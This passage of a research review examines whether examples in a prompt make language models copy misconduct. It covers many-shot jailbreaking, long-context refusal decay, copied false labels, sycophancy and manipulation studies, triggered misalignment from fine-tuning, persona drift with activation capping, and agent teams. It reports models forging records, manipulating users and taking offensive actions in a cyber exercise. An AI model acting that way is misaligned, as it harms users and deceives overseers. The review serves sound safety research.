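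This formula can't be right for very long prompts unless γ shrinks as examples accumulate, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. If α is 1 and γ is 0.02 for every pair, the evidence peaks at about 50 harmful examples and returns to its starting level at 101. In the experiments on Claude 2.0, the attack was still getting stronger at that point. It is plausible that similar examples overlap, but subtracting the overlap this way works only for short prompts.

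### Later studies that vary length and content

If long prompts weakened refusals whatever they contained, surrounding a harmful request with neutral text should be enough to weaken them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a control, using 100 harmful requests and 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models responded safely to 100 percent of the requests with no surrounding text, 96 percent with 16,000 tokens of it and 95 percent with 64,000.

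Much of that small decline came from one model. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent at 64,000 tokens, while the other 14 averaged 97 percent. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' safety, because a reply counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request. They still show that most of these models could read a great deal of neutral text without becoming much more likely to fulfill harmful requests.

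Results were less consistent for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80 percent and fell sharply in long prompts, but by then the model could no longer complete harmless tasks either, so the drop is not evidence that it would do more harm.

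Longer prompts can make a model refuse more often. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku's refusal rate on them rose from zero to 89.6 percent as the prompt grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. This shows that long prompts don't weaken every kind of refusal, though it doesn't show that the model became safer, since the questions weren't harmful.

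In *LongSafety* (2025), Lu, Cheng and colleagues paired harmful instructions with random words, unrelated documents or documents on the same subject, keeping the length fixed. All four models they compared were least safe with the related documents. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other. In a separate test of length, Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew, while the safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed. The added text in this test was related to the harmful subject and the most relevant passages came first, so relevance seems to matter more than length for the GPT models.

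Neutral text could still weaken refusals by making the harmful request a smaller part of what the model reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied this dilution in 15 safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. Dilution reduced detection more than length did. When neutral text lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts the classifiers caught fell from 76 to 25 percent. When the researchers reached the same length by repeating the unsafe text, the share fell only from 85 to 68 percent.

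If assistants work similarly, harmless filler should weaken their refusals more than harmful examples do. This prediction fits some of the results for Llama models but not those for the essays, which became less effective as they diluted the request further. Classifiers also do a different job from assistants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The effects of a prompt's length and its content are especially hard to separate in real conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models became much less safe as a persistent user kept pressing them, but the text also grew longer and the user's approach changed at the same time. The paper therefore says its results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause.

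### An experiment that would decide between the views

A better test would try every combination of content, length and opening instruction on current models, because two factors can have a large effect together even if neither has any effect alone.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind. A user gave an agent a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and later asked it to do a task the rule applied to. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of cases when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule, and in 1.0 percent of cases in each of the other three combinations. A study that started from a short history with the rule repeated, and changed only one factor at a time, would have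 found no difference.

For many-shot jailbreaking, the prompts could contain harmful requests with compliant answers, the same requests with refusals, harmless questions with helpful answers, harmless questions with insulting answers, or plain prose. Each kind should appear at several prompt lengths, with both long and short examples, so that longer prompts don't always contain more examples. Each prompt should also appear with an ordinary opening instruction and with a hostile one.

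The final requests should include harmless questions as well as harmful ones, which would show whether the model had started to copy insults and whether it could still respond sensibly to a prompt of that length. Researchers should also check the judge against human labels on replies to long prompts, and record the likelihood of chosen answers alongside the success rate. Chance alone can move a rate near 50 percent by about 14 points in either direction with 50 requests, but only by about 3 points with 1,000.

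If length is the main cause, all five kinds of text should weaken refusals by about the same amount, including the examples of refusal. If models copy what they see, compliant answers to harmful requests should weaken refusals of such requests the most, examples of refusal should make the model safer, and only the insulting answers should produce insults. If the examples create a general habit of answering, harmless questions with helpful answers should be nearly as effective as harmful examples, and plain prose should have little effect. If harmless text weakens refusals only after a hostile instruction, the results from Kim's team would mainly show how such text strengthens an instruction to misbehave.

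## Which kinds of bad conduct are copied

Studies of copying count very different outputs as misconduct. A model may explain how to commit fraud, answer "yes" to a callous statement, insult the user, label a cheerful review "negative", or make a lonely user feel guilty for ending a conversation. Evidence that examples in the prompt can produce one of these outputs doesn't show that they can produce the others.

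| Conduct | What the model does in the tests | Evidence that examples in a prompt cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving forbidden information | Answers a request it should refuse | Strong, though some newer models resist |
| Professing bad views | Answers yes or no to a statement about itself | Strong, in models from several developers |
| Insulting the user | Replies to a harmless question with abuse | Strong, but mostly from one model |
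| Stating falsehoods | Gives a wrong label or answer | Strong for one-word labels |
| Manipulating the user | Flatters, deceives or pressures the person it is talking to | Very little |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scores misconduct in two ways. For dangerous content and abuse, it counts a refusal as good conduct. For invented facts, deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it compares the answer with a reference and excludes refusals, since they contain no answer to compare.

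Weaker refusals could therefore explain a rise in dangerous content, but not a rise in agreement with users who are wrong.

### Help with deception and professed views

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, "deception" is a category of request. The user asks for help deceiving someone else, such as a plan for a fraud, and the model fails the test if it provides that help. The model may still be honest with the user. The high attack success rates in this category show that Claude 2.0 would help a user deceive other people, but not that it would deceive the user.

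The yes/no questions about Machiavellian traits are even less like manipulation. Answering "Yes" doesn't manipulate anyone, and a capable manipulator would probably answer "No".

Bigelow and colleagues chose sets of such questions that they expected models to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples. That was sensible for studying the shape of the curve, but it means their results can't show how easily models copy bad conduct in general.

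The views a model professes would matter more if they predicted what it does. To test this, researchers could give a model the yes/no examples, ask it to advise a user who could be harmed by bad advice, and check whether the advice gets worse.

### What happens inside a model that copies falsehoods

The best evidence on falsehoods comes from simple classification tasks. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 11 models on prompts with up to 40 labelled examples from 14 datasets, on subjects such as film reviews and hate speech. Each prompt had one version with correct labels and another in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, as in Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests with reversed labels.

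With 40 wrongly labelled examples, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correctly labelled ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels wrong lowered it by 12. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J came to favour the particular wrong label that the examples used for that kind of text, whereas confusion alone would have spread its errors over all the wrong labels.

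Halawi and colleagues then looked for where inside the models the errors began. A model processes text in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens turns the activations after any layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. It then diverged sharply, at about the same layer on nearly every dataset for a given model. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

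After that point, incorrect examples made the predictions worse from layer to layer. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because the model would do better if it stopped early. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, with and without the later layers.

| Model | Wrong labels, all layers | Wrong labels, later layers off | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, later layers off |
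|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the benefit is clear for GPT-J and much less certain for the other two. In GPT-J, switching off only the attention heads in the later layers helped about as much as switching off those layers entirely.

Some attention heads look back at earlier texts of the same type and copy their labels. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads, after the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described. They identified five in GPT-J using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, then disabled them and tested the model on 14 real datasets. This closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with incorrect ones, with little loss of accuracy when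 the labels were correct. Disabling five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, disabling the original five closed about 15 percent of the gap.

So partway through its processing, GPT-J often had better information about the right answer than its final answer reflected. Liu's later study of repeated labels found a similar pattern in small models. Copied errors therefore seem different from errors caused by ignorance, which suggests that a monitor could detect some of them inside the model. But the five attention heads explain less than half of the effect, and disabling a head can disturb a model in ways unrelated to copying.

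Giving a wrong label is also not the same as lying. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls an output deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would serve the model's instructed goals if a trusting reader acted on it. The wrong labels in Halawi's study often meet the first condition, but no goal in the task depends on anyone believing them. They are more like careless work. Halawi and colleagues cite earlier findings that OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing programs, was more likely to produce insecure code when the prompt contained insecure code.

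### Flattery, lies and pressure in conversation

Few experiments put an assistant's flattery, lies or pressure into a prompt and then score its later replies for the same conduct. Most related studies change something else.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite kind of example, showing three small open models an assistant that resisted pressure from a user. With the best setting for each model and dataset, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points. That figure is optimistic, because nobody would know the best setting in advance, and the effect varied unpredictably between models and datasets. If examples of resistance can reduce sycophancy, examples of flattery may well increase it, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

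In other studies, the user pressures the model. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested models with a multiple-choice question followed by several challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure or stating a different answer as fact. Once a model gives in, the conversation contains an example of it doing so, which it may copy. But the user also keeps pushing, so the results can't separate the effect of copying from that of continued pressure.

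Some models can maintain a false story when instructed to deceive. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers told models to deceive the user and then asked a follow-up question. When the models deceived again, up to 88 percent of their answers were consistent with the first lie. This doesn't show that one lie leads to another, because the models had instructions to lie.

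*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these studies of manipulation, varied the model's goals. It had 13 models hold four-turn conversations with a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a product or seeking emotional support. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence.

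Yue and colleagues then gave two of the models new goals. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to prioritize an outcome such as greater user dependence, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When it had to protect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. The same goals had little effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

Across the models, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence appeared mainly in the later turns. This could be because a model copied its own earlier manipulation, or because it pursued the same goal throughout the conversation.

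*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) came closer to testing copied deception. Each of its 100 scenarios listed three harmful steps that had already been taken and offered four next steps, two of them harmful. Under neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. When the instructions also demanded consistency with the earlier conduct, they chose one in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios. With the same demand but a harmless history, none of the 17 models tested chose a harmful step in more than 8 percent of scenarios, so the effect depended on the harmful history.

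Some of the steps the models chose were deceptive. In one scenario, a student had discarded inconvenient survey responses, and a supervisor asked for the original data. When the prompt demanded consistency, nine of the 17 models chose to forge a record showing that the exclusions had been planned in advance, which goes further than repeating the earlier misconduct. But Rodríguez Salgado wrote the options, and there was no one to deceive. Choosing a listed forgery is much easier than misleading a suspicious person over several turns.

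Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful step in 76 percent of scenarios even under neutral instructions, although this fell to 47 percent when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options. Rodríguez Salgado did not test neutral instructions with a harmless history, so some of these choices may not have been the result of copying.

### A test of copied manipulation

A better experiment would begin with a conversation in which an assistant flatters, deceives or pressures a user. The user would then raise a new subject, and the model would write the remaining replies without being told to persuade or stay consistent. A control conversation would have the same number and length of turns but an honest assistant. Another prompt would present the manipulative conversation as a document about other people, to test whether the model copies the conduct only when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

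Each kind of manipulation needs its own score. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 for sycophancy, covering excessive agreement, praise and validation. A copying test should score these separately, because Chen, Feng and colleagues cite evidence that agreement and praise depend on different directions in a model's activations. Examples of lavish praise might produce more praise without making the model endorse a false claim. A test for false agreement could have the user state something plainly wrong about the new subject.

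*LH-Deception* (2025) treats inventing information, hiding important facts and being deliberately vague as separate kinds of deception. A test for deception would need to give the model facts that the user can't see, so that a judge could tell a lie from a mistake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines cues for pressure, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception.

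*LH-Deception* gives the judge the whole conversation, which helps it detect contradictions. In a copying test, though, manipulative early turns could make a later reply look worse than it is. Judges should score flattery and pressure based only on the new exchange, and use the rest of the conversation only to check facts. Testing with a simulated user would avoid harming anyone. People should still check a sample of the scores.

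If examples of flattery also led to lies and pressure, that would support the character view over the copying of a narrow habit.

### Whether narrow examples lead to broader misconduct

Examples of one kind of bad conduct can lead to other kinds, but only in some models. Claude 2.0 did not help with deception after seeing examples of discrimination alone, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro gave bad answers on unrelated subjects after seeing only eight examples of reckless advice.

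Liu and colleagues repeated the Gemini experiment with ten separate sets of advice on each topic. Every set had more effect when presented as an assistant's earlier replies than as documents. For financial advice, the gap ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points, depending on the set. A prompt with false beliefs instead of reckless advice produced a gap of 16.4 points, which suggests that examples needn't be dangerous to have a broader effect.

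In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the reckless examples, Gemini recommended cutting off the user's existing social support to force them to adapt. When the prompt presented the advice from those examples as documents instead, Gemini suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people. The first reply could do real harm to a lonely person, but Gemini gave the bad advice openly and did not need to mislead or pressure the user.

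This effect also differs from many-shot jailbreaking. For financial advice, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as Gemini refused more often. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most refused or became incoherent.

Liu and colleagues gave each answer a single score for how misaligned it was, so their rates don't show which faults spread. Domingues and colleagues studied this question for misconduct learned through fine-tuning. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could have very different faults. Measuring each kind separately for prompts would show whether reckless advice in a prompt makes a model generally malicious or mostly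 careless.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a broader change before the model replies. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to measure and control character traits through a model's activations. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations with and without a trait, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), much like the directions that Bigelow and colleagues used for steering. To produce the two sets of activations, researchers can give the model opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along the vector. *SYNC* (2026) describes three of the original traits: evil, which includes approving of cruelty; hallucinating, or presenting invented details as facts; and sycophancy.

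This measure could show whether each example in a prompt moves the model towards a trait, even while its replies still look normal. Researchers could also track several traits at once to see whether examples of flattery move only the sycophancy measure. The main difficulty is that a model reading about cruelty may have similar activations to one about to be cruel. Presenting the same text as a document would help separate the two.

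Liu and colleagues cite the persona-vector research as evidence that text in a prompt can bring out character traits. They tested Gemini on 35 questions from that research, covering seven traits. The rate of misaligned answers was 51 to 68 percentage points higher when reckless advice was presented as earlier replies than when it was presented as documents, depending on the topic and layout. These gaps are larger than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were designed to bring out the traits. The experiment measured only Gemini's answers, so it doesn't show that any persona vector caused them.

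### When the misconduct comes from training

A harmless prompt can also bring out misconduct that a model learned in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

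The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers as a Python string (text inside a program), models trained on just 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

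Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The fault is in the model's weights, and a cue in the prompt, such as a fishing trip or a Python string, triggers it. Removing the cue hides the fault without fixing it. Conditional misalignment resembles copying because the conduct depends on the prompt and spreads to subjects that the training data didn't cover, but the cues are not examples of bad conduct that the model could copy.

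Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found another difference between the effects of training and prompts. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, then tested them on questions at various distances from the training data, measured in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. When the researchers used prompts to give a model a bad persona, they found no such trend.

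This suggests that learning misconduct from narrow training data differs somewhat from adopting an evil persona. The comparison is less informative about many-shot prompts, because assigning a persona is different from showing examples of its conduct. The scores were also imprecise, as the automatic judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with people's ratings.

A few examples of insecure code in a prompt could both show a model what to copy and cue misconduct it learned in training. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning, with and without the examples. If the examples had a much larger effect after fine-tuning, copying alone would not explain the difference. Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data, so they can't rule out that some of Gemini's response to reckless advice comes from misconduct it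 learned in training.

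## Copying in ordinary conversations and agent work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the bad examples and put them into the prompt. Ordinary use can also fill a prompt with examples, because each reply a model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one. A model that flatters a user in its third reply reads that flattery before writing its fourth. Agents also read messages from other agents they work with. One lapse could therefore make another more likely, even when nobody is attacking the model.

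For this to happen, a model must first misbehave without an example and then copy its own bad conduct. Most studies of long conversations measure something broader called persona drift, a change in the character a model's answers express. Drift can have causes other than copying, and it can be harmless.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far the model is from its usual assistant character. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in every role under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

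A second model checked the answers, and the researchers dropped those in which the model had not taken on the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, then did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in the direction v. When Lu and colleagues searched separately for the main way the roles differed from each other, they found a similar direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Adding the direction to base models made them describe their purpose more often as that of a therapist or consultant. This fits the persona view that post-training builds the Assistant from characters in the pre-training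 text.

The researchers then had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the experiment with three models as the user.

All three models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing, but moved much further from the Assistant in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept them within that range, while messages that revealed distress or pressed a model to describe its inner experience moved them away from the Assistant.

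### From drift to harmful replies

A reply can be far from the Assistant without being harmful, so Lu and colleagues tested whether the two are linked. They gave models a role and an innocent question in the first turn, then one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful replies. The role also mattered, since a demon gave harmful replies more often than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

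These figures come from assigned roles. The evidence that gradual drift leads to harm comes from a handful of staged conversations. In one, a user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama failed to recognise a mental health emergency and encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

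To keep models near the Assistant, the researchers used a method called activation capping. It changes the activations h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is a threshold. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. If the position is 7, the formula leaves it there. The method therefore sets a minimum position, despite its name.

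Lu and colleagues applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers, it cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

Without capping, these prompts worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, which may slightly overstate the benefit. When they replayed the user messages from the staged conversations, the capped models encouraged contact with other people and stopped reinforcing the user's delusions.

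### Drift in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift in coding, where Lu's team had found very little. They collected 57 real coding-agent sessions from 29 donors. For their main comparison, they tested 23 models from 10 organisations at up to 12 points in one session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

At each point they copied the session, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked a question such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that one question couldn't affect the next. In a control condition, meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure replaced the session. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that it fully kept the assistant's usual manner:

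drift = average score after filler − average score after the session

In one typical pair, the model said it had no preferences when asked after the filler, but chose Python when asked after the session. Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. Among those tested at all 12 test points, drift ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

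The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points, but scores from judges in other model families differed even on its direction. The combined estimate from five judges was about 1 percent of the scale. Ding and colleagues therefore rely more on measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, and on differences between models. Every judge's scores, for instance, showed more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

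Naming a favourite language is harmless, and the study did not test whether drifted models were more likely to do harm. It did find some practical problems. After the session, four Claude models more often broke an instruction to reply with a single command and no introduction. Several models from other developers followed the format but wrote much longer replies.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once, brought nearly all the models close to the maximum score. It said that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and included an example of a one-line command. The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the reminder almost gives away the answer to a question about preferences. It also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. On other strict formats, it improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo exchange that didn't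 mention the model's persona. Ding and colleagues accept that it works as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

### Why the coding results differ

The two studies defined and measured drift differently.

| | Lu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding conversations | Up to 15 turns | 28 to 2,484 user turns |
| Models | Three open models | 23 open and commercial models in the main comparison |
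| Replies measured | Answers to coding requests | Answers to personal questions that interrupted the coding |
| Measure | Position on the Assistant Axis | Score for the manner of the reply |

Session length probably isn't the main explanation for the drift. Ding and colleagues found that, at the start of their main session, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. Across all sessions, drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly.

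The kind of reply seems to matter more. A model can remain a conventional assistant while it fixes a bug, but be more likely to express a preference when someone asks for one. In coding conversations, Lu's team measured only replies to tasks like fixing a bug, while in other conversations, personal questions moved their models away from the Assistant. The two measures may also track different things, since Ding's team couldn't reproduce the change in manner by steering a model's activations along the one axis they tried.

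### Is drift a form of copying?

The therapy-like conversations began without misconduct in the prompt, so copying can't explain how the drift started. The user's messages are a more likely cause. Copying could still have kept the drift going once the model had written a few unusual replies.

Lu and colleagues examined this with about 15,000 user messages per model. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the previous reply's position.

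If that were right, copying would play a small part, but the numbers don't establish that it is. In a therapy-like conversation, nearly every message is about feelings and many replies are far from the Assistant. The latest message would therefore predict a reply's position well even if the model just stayed where its earlier replies had left it. The change from one reply to the next would also be hard to predict in that case.

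A better test would keep the user's messages the same and change only the model's earlier replies. Most of the material already exists, because each replayed conversation has a drifted version and a capped one. Researchers could switch off the capping just before the final reply and see whether that reply still depended on which earlier replies were in the prompt.

The coding sessions give mixed evidence. Drift didn't grow over a session, though it should have if models copied their own manner a little more with each turn. Coding agents regularly summarise the history to free up space. This removes examples, so it should also have reduced drift if copying were the cause, but across 169 summaries drift changed by an average of only −0.03 points.

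But a model may need only a few examples to copy a manner. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight, so a similar effect could reach its limit early in a session. Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled sessions, and sessions from unrelated work, caused about as much drift as the original, while text without real content did not. The drift therefore doesn't depend on the particular history of one session, but copying could still explain it, because a shuffled session still shows an assistant that writes bluntly and makes choices.

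If the models were copying, most were copying a different model. All 23 read a session that Claude had written, so models from other developers were reading another model's turns.

### Continuing a record of misconduct

Researchers can test self-copying more directly by giving a model a record in which it has already misbehaved and checking whether it keeps misbehaving. In Rodríguez Salgado's *History Anchors*, four recent Claude and GPT models did not continue the misbehavior when given only a bad record, but they usually did when the prompt also required consistency.

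In one staged conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, a model recovered from its own earlier misconduct. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the normal range as it answered. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although its earlier unethical replies were still in the prompt.

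Good replies may therefore offset bad ones, much as extra harmless examples made two of the models in Dai and Patel's study less likely to comply with harmful requests. But this is only one conversation, and Qwen might have been more likely to refuse the passport request anyway because it was on a new subject.

Developers also replay records of real incidents. Anthropic examined a case in which a Claude model took offensive actions on the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

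That edit tested whether a mistaken belief about the setting explained the conduct. To test for copying, researchers would need to compare how the model acts when given a transcript with earlier offensive actions and when given the same transcript without them.

A related weakness is susceptibility to prefill, which is text that someone else writes in the model's voice for it to continue. A susceptible model continues bad text instead of rejecting it. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefill.

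### What models pick up from each other

When two models talk, each can copy the other as well as itself. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, telling one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired different models, and others paired a model with a copy of itself.

Debates between copies settled into a pattern typical of the model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these patterns attractors, a term for states towards which a system tends to move. To measure how different models affected each other, they converted each final message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then calculated

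contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' final messages when paired ÷ distance when each debated itself)

Contraction averaged 23.6 percent over 17 pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended about 1 percent further apart. Shared subject matter probably explains some of the contraction. The final messages of a paired debate respond to the same conversation, whereas the comparison messages come from two separate ones, so the paired messages would tend to be closer even if neither model adopted the other's habits.

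Some models were also influenced more than others. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67 on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does when paired with a copy of itself, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual pattern.

Scores for particular habits are better evidence of copying. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners did so more when debating it than when debating copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the largest effect on how much their partners used flattery. Flattery here included praise for the conversation as well as for the other speaker.

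This suggests that flattery can spread without planted examples. The flattered model could also be responding politely to praise, which needn't become a habit. Ko and Geiping could distinguish these explanations by moving that model to a conversation with a neutral partner while keeping the earlier debate in its prompt. Their study shows that style spreads between models, but it does not test whether serious misconduct does.

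When two models copy each other, a small tendency could in principle grow into a strong one. Ko and Geiping describe an earlier Anthropic report in which more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. In the new debates, opinions did not generally escalate in this way. When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their views settled at a level typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

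### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

Teams of agents can behave worse than a single agent even if the agents don't copy each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else.

In one of the tasks, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases, a share called the safety score, and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would alone cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

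In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other Claude models. A model's gap on this task did not reliably predict its gap on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

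Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. The table shows how much of the single agent's average advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences.

| Differences taken into account | Single agent's advantage in safety score |
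|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. The largest drop in the gap comes from attempts at a fix, which are so close to the outcome that they may explain little about its deeper cause. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

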